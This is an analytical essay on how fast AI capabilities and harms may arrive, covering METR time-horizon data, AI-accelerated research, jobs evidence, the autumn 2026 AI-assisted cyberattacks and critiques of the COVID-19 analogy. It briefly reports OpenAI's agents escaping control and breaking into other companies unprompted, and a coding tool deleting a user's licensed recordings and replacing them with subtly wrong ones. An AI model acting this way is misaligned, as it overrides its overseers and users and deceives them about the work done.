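The horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it needed harder tasks.

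The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data on METR's earlier tasks to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR had consistently misjudged those task times by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

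A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and METR counts a task as two hours long if a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do it in that time. The AI agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding high-scoring answers, also works best when a computer can do the scoring. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to other fields.

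METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes one in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on such tasks too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

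In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if the gap stayed the same, real work would lag behind METR's tasks by about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer. However, researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and they probably attempt harder ones as the agents improve, so success at work may understate their progress.

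The trend could also slow down. METR has seen no sign of this so far, but the early part of a curve that later flattens looks like an exponential. Progress has depended on huge increases in computing power, and the supply of chips, electricity and money is limited.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could bend upwards instead if AI helps to build better AI. The strongest evidence that this has begun is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen interviews at the company and internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times as fast. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration,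 or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment and volunteered that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period.

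METR had not been predisposed to find an acceleration. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it thought Anthropic's evidence for this was inadequate. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though it still thought the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.)

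Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In this argument, progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If AI doubles the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means they are improving three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour, and computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of progress in algorithms therefore takes nine times as much labour.

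Cotra puts the increase at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. Such estimates are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

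The result also depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the total would rise from 2 to 2.8, algorithms would contribute 1.8, and researchers would need only about three times as much labour (1.8² ≈ 3.2).

The smaller number fits better with what OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

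If agents did half of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of it. This comparison is inexact because agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but it shows how much the remaining human work limits the speedup. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in August people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities.

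AI could speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, which produces more research and, in turn, better AI. Suppose computing power is fixed. If each improvement leads to another that is 80% as large, the improvements shrink towards zero and add up to five times the first. If each is instead 120% as large as the last, progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it.

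Davidson thinks METR's report makes it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an explosion will follow. Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power would cancel out any increase in labour, though the shortage could still become decisive later. Davidson says the loop of AI improving AI "could go either way", but he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

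### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the fullest case for gradual change. It divides progress into stages that move at different speeds. First, researchers invent a method, such as a way to train language models. Companies then turn it into an application, such as a program that drafts doctors' notes. Diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms and institutions, comes last and usually takes longest, because organisations have to change how they work to benefit from it. Time horizons measure what models can do, so they are weak evidence about these later stages.

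Applications take time because a program that does well in its developer's tests can fail in use. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers at one hospital found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases. Regulators and lawyers slow adoption further in areas where mistakes can kill people.

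Electricity is their main example of slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899. A typical factory had one steam engine that turned all its machines through shafts and belts. Owners who swapped the engine for one large electric motor gained little. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor and arranging the floor to suit the flow of work, but this often meant building a new factory. The big rise in productivity came in the 1920s.

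AI has an advantage that electricity lacked, because it reaches customers over the existing internet and can help them learn to use it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This growth suggests that customers find AI useful. Because revenue started small, it could grow for years with little visible effect and then become important quickly. If spending on AI made up 0.1% of a country's income, two years of growth at the 2026 rate would raise it to 6.4%.

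Counting users can exaggerate diffusion, since many people use little of what a product can do. In August 2025 Sam Altman disclosed that before OpenAI released GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had used its reasoning models on a given day, although these were much better at hard problems. Within days of the release, the share rose to 7%. Habit had kept people from using the better models, but a change to the product quickly removed part of that obstacle.

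Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their argument in a statement of common ground, written in late 2025 with Kokotajlo and others from the *AI 2027* group. Both groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that such AI is close. In November 2026, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by models falling short on open-ended tasks.

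Given this concession, AI companies are the most important exception to the argument from diffusion. They build the tools, their staff know how to use them, and no hospital or regulator has to approve their use. Even there, adoption is uneven. Kahn reports that in August the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of computing a day to run agents, while those at the 90th percentile used at least $7,000. But an organisation of a few thousand enthusiasts can change its habits in months, and it may be able to automate its own research without anyone else having to change.

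### Jobs and productivity

If AI were already causing a sudden shock to work, young office workers would probably feel it first, because they do many of the simpler tasks that AI can take over. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

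The timing leaves some doubt that AI caused the decline. The decline began around the release of ChatGPT, before most employers had done much with it. Interest rates were also rising, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology companies and controlled for troubles that affected whole firms, so interest rates and technology cutbacks probably do not explain all of it.

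Other studies have found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) matched official records with a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, and ruled out an average effect on pay or hours of more than about 1%. The workers said AI saved them roughly 3% of their time. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had during earlier technological changes, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT was released.

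In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but finding no rise in unemployment does not obviously serve that interest, since the company's chief executive has predicted large job losses.

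These results are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, losing 13% of their jobs would remove only about 0.26% of all jobs, too few to notice in national figures. Employers also seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff, which spreads the change over years. One serious limitation of the studies is that most of their data come from before 2026, when the models were much weaker. They show that earlier AI did not cause a sudden shock to employment, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the agents that companies use today.

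AI use is further ahead in programming than in most work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap, and it appeared even in the industry where AI works best.

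The economist Jason Furman reached a similar view of the whole economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of rising share prices. These gains come from spending on AI rather than from using it. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The evidence on jobs and output so far favours gradual change, although steady exponential growth would also look small this early.

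### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Criminals can use AI without redesigning a factory or satisfying a regulator, so cyberattacks are a good test of whether some harms can arrive quickly even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

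Figures from Japan suggest how abrupt the rise was. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times higher. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI. The number of separate attacks may have grown less, because one attack on a shared supplier can produce reports from many customers. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

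Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking ability only in April. Although the attackers mostly used weaker models, AI hacking went from a laboratory result to a widespread nuisance within months.

Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. A hospital could not use a program that failed 99 times in 100, but a criminal who tried such a program on 500 targets would have a 99% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Unreliability, which delays most useful applications of AI, therefore hardly delays attacks. Defenders face the usual delays, because a company has to test a software fix before installing it and may have to shut down a system during installation.

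The autumn attacks were still far from a catastrophe. The UK agency said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The speed of the attacks counts against the case for gradual change, but the agency's finding on prevention supports it, along with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar defences can work against AI. However, these defences only help organisations that have adopted them, and many had not done so after decades of advice.

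### Which harms could be sudden?

A harm can arrive suddenly when a small group can cause it without waiting for anyone else to change. The table applies this test to the main dangers. The speeds are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attackers get a capable model | Weeks to months |
| Agents escaping their developer's control | A company runs capable agents with weak safeguards | Hours to days |
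| Intelligence explosion | AI automates AI research, and computing power does not hold it back | Months to years, if it happens |
| Biological attack | Someone gets AI's help, and also materials and laboratory skill | Slow to prepare, sudden once released |
| Loss of office jobs | Thousands of employers reorganise their work | Years, with sharper falls in recessions |
| Higher productivity | Most industries reorganise their work | Years to decades |

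OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and their escape did not depend on any other institution adopting them. An intelligence explosion would also begin inside a company, so slow adoption by the rest of the economy would do little to delay it. The company would still need chips and electricity from outside. The effects such AI could then have on the world are harder to predict. It could attack computers immediately, but it would probably have to rely on people, or build machines, to do most physical work.

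Biological weapons are a mixed case. A model can provide instructions in minutes, but someone still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work, which gives the authorities a chance to intervene. If an attack succeeded and the disease was contagious, cases would then double at a rate that depends on the disease, whatever the pace of AI.

Jobs are the clearest example of slow change, but even they could disappear in bursts. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all the American job losses in routine occupations since the 1980s had come during recessions, although machines improved throughout the period. Employers tend to put off layoffs while business is good, then make them all at once when they have to cut costs, and they do not rehire the workers afterwards. If AI becomes able to do much office work over the next few years, a recession could eliminate many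 office jobs within months.

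## Where do comparisons between AI and COVID-19 hold, and where do they fail?

The most widely read warning about AI in early 2026 compared it to the arrival of COVID-19. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X in February. It had 65 million views within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. The comparison treats AI as a single fast event, but some of AI's harms could arrive within days and others over decades.

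### Shumer's argument

In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shorter version of his essay for Fortune, Shumer (2026) compares the present to February 2020, when anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, the world had changed. He believes AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. The original essay, which *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) reprints in part, adds that AI has begun to help build AI. The table separates Shumer's observations from his predictions.

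| Step in the argument | Kind of claim | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic both released much better programming models on 5 February | Checkable fact | Correct |
| Shumer describes an app, leaves for four hours and returns to work that is "usually perfect" | Personal report | Other users had mixed results |
| AI can do longer and longer tasks, so it will work alone for days within a year, weeks within two and months within three | Measured trend, then forecast | On course, for tasks like METR's |
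| AI helps to build its successors and may do so alone in one to two years | Company statements, then forecast | First part correct, second part open |
| Lawyers, doctors and accountants will soon go through what programmers have | Inference from one occupation | Little sign of it in employment data |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Forecast borrowed from Dario Amodei | Open |
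| Readers should pay for a good model, practise for an hour a day and save money | Advice | Sensible even if the forecasts are wrong |

Shumer's personal report drew the sharpest criticism. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus objects that Shumer gave no data on how often the new models make mistakes. Marcus cites Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had advised people to stock up in February 2020. Piper found Anthropic's programming tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with subtly wrong ones of its own.

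Marcus also points out that METR's time horizons require only a 50% success rate. That is a fair correction, but the forecast has done well, since November's 27-hour horizon is more than three eight-hour working days.

The claim that AI builds AI had less evidence behind it in February than it does now. OpenAI had written that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped its staff debug the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines about a model that "built itself" an overstatement, since other software companies were using AI for similar jobs. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is much better evidence than any Shumer had.

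None of these steps depends on COVID-19. The comparison only adds a reason to distrust one's own disbelief, because people who laughed at the stockpilers in February 2020 were wrong. Disbelief is sometimes correct, though, as it was about predictions of general collapse on 1 January 2000.

### The replies

John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology show, accepts that AI is growing exponentially but dislikes the analogy. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, points out that an epidemic has a ceiling because it runs out of people to infect. Mathematicians describe such growth with a logistic curve. If N is the number of cases so far, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, new cases appear at the rate

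dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Coogan argues that AI has far more room to grow than COVID-19 did, but that people will experience it as a series of S-curves, each slowing at a bottleneck and giving them time to adjust. A ceiling is less reassuring than it sounds, because it barely slows early growth. When cases have reached 1% of the ceiling, they are still growing at 99% of the exponential rate, so the curve looks exponential when a warning would be most useful.

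Coogan's better point is that warning everyone made more sense for COVID-19, which anyone could catch, than it does for AI. Surgical patients still want a human to operate, and a surgeon who learns about programming agents in February 2026 can do little with the information.

Nicolle Weeks, who writes about AI and work, argues that Shumer confused what AI can do with how fast organisations change. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return and only 12% both raised revenue and cut costs. The bank Morgan Stanley took two years to get an AI assistant from first trials to thousands of its financial advisers. COVID-19 forced every country to respond at once, whereas each company adopts AI at its own pace.

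Weeks also makes the best objection to the rhetoric, which is that the analogy makes scepticism feel like denial. Readers remember having doubted the pandemic and don't want to repeat the mistake, so they may stop asking for evidence. But Weeks's evidence is about employers and doesn't apply to criminals, who did not need two years of trials before using AI in the autumn's cyberattacks.

Pavón draws a similar contrast in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, calling COVID-19 "indifferent to human institutions" and arguing that markets, regulators and liability rules stand between AI and the public. This exaggerates the difference, because the death toll from COVID-19 still depended heavily on institutions, as New Zealand and Taiwan showed.

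Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, object that AI is a tool people direct, while an epidemic happens to them. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt…* (2026), they describe Thomas Wagner, who used Google's Gemini to research his son's life-threatening illness and get help from experts. They fear that comparing AI to a pandemic will push legislators to restrict something valuable. They add that people's behaviour during COVID-19 was poorly matched to the risk.

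A virus has no benefits to lose, so the only harm from suppressing one comes from the suppression measures themselves. Restricting AI also takes away some of what AI would have done for people like Wagner, and any policy calculation should include this difference. Their claim that people direct AI now looks weaker. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies without anyone at OpenAI telling them to, and a tool that anyone can direct is also available to criminals.

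### An earlier and more careful comparison

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, compared AI with the pandemic nearly six years before Shumer did. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020), which she labelled "fairly speculative", compares how institutions respond to the two dangers and does not suggest that AI would spread like a virus.

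"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to world-changing. Krakovna used Paul Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year for four years, whereas the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year.

Krakovna used the response to COVID-19 to argue that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. In a slow takeoff, people could learn from weaker AI, notice warning signs and agree in time that they had a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had all these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had seen SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's notice from China, yet in March people were still calling the virus "just like the flu".

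In a later review of the post, Krakovna added that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid spoiling Christmas, even though early lockdowns were by then known to work better. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice.

The comparison with COVID-19 is weakest on timing. Governments took roughly two months to act in early 2020, which was disastrously slow when cases were doubling every three days but would be quick in an AI takeoff lasting years. AI companies can also decide not to build a dangerous system, an option nobody had with the virus. However, more time does not guarantee an adequate response, since even a century of warning was not enough for asbestos.

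The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the kind of warning sign Krakovna had in mind. The White House's voluntary accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the escape. By comparison, most governments took about six weeks to act forcefully after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency in 2020, though they faced a much larger immediate threat.

### Does AI grow like an epidemic?

An analogy is informative when both cases share the features that produced the outcome in the first. The early warnings about COVID-19 were credible partly because epidemiologists knew why cases were multiplying. Each patient infected two or three others, and this would continue until people kept apart or became immune.

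The causes of AI progress are also fairly well known. Companies buy more computing power and improve their algorithms. But this progress continues only if investors and managers keep choosing to pursue it, while a virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should. AI that automated its own research would be more like a virus, although it would still need chips and electricity that people supply.

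AI capabilities, like COVID-19 cases, have a doubling time. In February 2026, Sky News' *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* warned that small changes to METR's tests might have altered the result, and that progress could as easily be slowing as speeding up. METR's later results on harder tasks make a slowdown look unlikely. COVID-19 case counts in March 2020 were no more reliable than METR's measurements.

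However, COVID-19 spread much faster than AI is improving. In a month, infections that double every three days grow about a thousandfold, while time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by about 21%. A government that delays for a month therefore falls behind much less with AI than it did with COVID-19, at least where the harm grows at the same rate as the time horizon.

The largest gap in the analogy is that harm from AI may not keep pace with the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. In an epidemic, deaths rise roughly in proportion to infections. If about one infected person in a hundred dies, a hundred times as many infections will mean roughly a hundred times as many deaths. Nobody has a similar rate for converting longer programming tasks into lost jobs or a chance of AI takeover. The harm might grow more slowly than task length, or it might stay near zero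 until models pass some unknown level of capability and then jump.

COVID-19 death counts were also misleading because people who died of the disease had typically caught it about three weeks earlier, so even a perfect lockdown left weeks of deaths to come. Some AI harms have a similar lag, because criminals can use an open-weight model months after its release. But a company that finds a fault in a closed model can usually switch the model off, which stops the harm at once unless the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

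### Precedents, exposure and motives

Specialists in 2020 could get a rough range for how bad the new virus might be by comparing it with SARS and with the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 1957. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs also have precedents, such as electricity and earlier office computers, but forecasts of an AI takeover have none.

Coogan is right that AI does not threaten every job equally, but the danger from COVID-19 was uneven too. Almost anyone could catch the virus, though old people were far more likely to die of it than young people. A reader commenting on Coogan's article called AI a "reverse COVID", because the hands-on workers most endangered by the virus are the least likely to lose their jobs to AI. The comparison fits better for harms other than job loss. A cyberattack on a hospital can hurt patients who have never used AI, and an AI takeover would affect everyone.

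Most epidemiologists had little to gain from alarming people, but Shumer sells an AI product, and Pavón notes that the value of Shumer's company rises with the sense of urgency. Marcus recalls that Shumer once made apparently exaggerated claims about his own model, and that others could not reproduce them. This is a good reason to ignore Shumer's anecdote about perfect apps, but not METR's measurements or people such as Coxon who gave up money to issue a warning. Chilson and Frazier also have a cause, since they end by recommending laws to promote the use of AI.

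The last big difference is that governments in 2020 already knew a remedy. Keeping infected people away from others works against any disease that spreads through close contact, even before anyone has identified the virus. Software updates and other ordinary defences do the same for cyberattacks. But specialists don't agree on any method that would keep AI much more capable than people under control. Stopping development would prevent the danger if everyone complied, but that would probably be hard to achieve. In 1939, Szilard could not get even a handful of physicists to keep their fission research secret.

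### Will there be a fire alarm?

By mid-March 2020, hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed, and it was very hard to deny that the virus was serious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) that no event will make the danger of AI that clear until it is too late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly everything people can.

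Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke. If each student in a group had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, about 98% of groups would have done so (1 − 0.25³).

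Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as evidence of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone knows at the same moment that they can leave without embarrassment. Advances in AI are more like smoke, because somebody can always explain them away. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many people decided that chess required less intelligence than they had thought.

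Yudkowsky argues that people cannot rely on experts to warn them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. He concludes that people who put off work on AI safety until everyone agrees that AGI is close will never start in time.

Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, doubts that even fires have alarms of this kind. Grace (2021) describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which an actual alarm rang and people sitting with actors still stayed in their seats. Grace thinks alarms mostly help when they wake people who have not noticed a fire, or when someone in authority has told people to leave if they hear one.

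According to Grace, concern about a danger usually builds gradually. For example, one person mentions a smell of smoke, another agrees, and someone goes to look. Each person who risks embarrassment makes it easier for the next person to do so. She finds that a few worried scientists persuaded others over time in both the response to ozone loss and the pause on recombinant DNA, with no single alarm behind either.

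Events since then fit Grace's description better. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made a complaint about safety much like Coxon's, had 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million that September, perhaps partly because the escape in July had made people more willing to listen.

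Yudkowsky had also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep ridiculing fears of catastrophe until AGI was very near. By late 2026 several of them were asking for a slowdown, so either AGI is still some way off or he was wrong about how its approach would look. But concern can build gradually and still be too slow. Concern about COVID-19 also built gradually, and most governments took until March 2020 to treat it as a serious threat.

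Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. They write the evacuation rule long before there is any smoke, when caution doesn't look like panic. METR thinks Anthropic's July models may have crossed an early warning threshold, which is this kind of alarm. The threshold is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what a company must do when a model crosses it.

### What other comparisons would suggest

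Someone who compares AI to the year 2000 problem instead of COVID-19 will want engineers to find and repair specific faults, will expect little disruption and will be suspicious of consultants. That approach is reasonable for software security but a poor guide to AI as a whole, which has no fixed deadline and no list of faulty lines to correct.

The ozone treaty is a possible precedent for AI, since a few companies make the most capable AI models, much as a few once made most CFCs. But a harmless substitute is much harder to find for AI. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas kept their food cold, whereas people buy AI for its ability to do difficult work, which is also what makes it dangerous.

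The history of nuclear fission suggests that a warning may itself do harm. Shumer repeats Amodei's comparison of future AI to a country of geniuses. Amodei says a national security adviser would call such a country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". A government that believes this may try to slow AI down everywhere, or it may try to build such AI first, much as the United States set out to build an atomic bomb because it feared Germany might build one.

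A person can go from supporting repairs to supporting a treaty, and then an arms race, just by changing what they compare AI to, without learning anything new about AI. Each comparison is useful for the feature it shares with AI and misleading about the rest. To choose a policy, a government also needs to estimate what each measure would cost and how much danger it would remove.

### Applying the action threshold

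The response to COVID-19 can serve as a rough guide to how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. Stanford economist Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output when facing a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending might be justified. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody had shown that 4% was the right amount.

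His main argument does not depend on the comparison with the pandemic. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year. When Jones varies the assumptions, the best level of spending still averages above 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing. It is not worthwhile when the risk is low and the money achieves little. How much the money achieves is the hardest part to judge, because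 nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes.

The action threshold, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent, shows the same thing more simply. On Jones's figures, everyone's lives are together worth about 118 years of national income, which the table rounds down to 100. The costs and effects are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Cost, in years of national income | Share of the loss prevented | Threshold |
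|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, incident reporting and cyber defence, at 0.1% of income for ten years | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| A ten-year halt that every developer obeys, at 5% of income a year | 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| The same halt, if it also delays major medical advances | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| A ten-year halt in one country while others continue | 0.5 | 2% | 25% |

Three people who all put the chance of catastrophe at 8% could still disagree about whether to halt AI development worldwide. The first thinks governments could enforce a halt and supports one. The second agrees that they could enforce it but opposes it because she expects AI to cure diseases. Jones found in earlier work that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it would greatly reduce deaths from other causes. The third opposes a halt because he thinks other countries would carry on regardless. If a halt gave the lead to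 a more careless developer, it could increase the danger, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

Real disputes look much like this, including the one between Amodei and the AI Futures Project over a general pause. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not necessarily lead them to agree. They would learn more from evidence on whether countries can verify that others have stopped, and on how much safer a slowdown would make the next models.

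All three people in the example should support the measures in the first row. The case for cyber defence doesn't depend on a catastrophe, because AI-assisted attacks are already happening. Incident reports would also help everyone estimate the risk, and a government can repeal a reporting rule that proves useless. Masks and tests deserved the same broad support in February 2020.

Inexpensive measures are easy to agree on partly because they do so little. In the example, a government that took only the first-row measures would still face 99% of the expected loss. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes options between these measures and a complete halt, such as moving money and researchers from very large models to other projects, or stopping particular kinds of work until developers can show that the work is safe. The geneticists of 1974 chose a similar option. Such a limited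 halt gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a complete one and is easier to reverse, but governments would still need a way to check that rival developers were complying.
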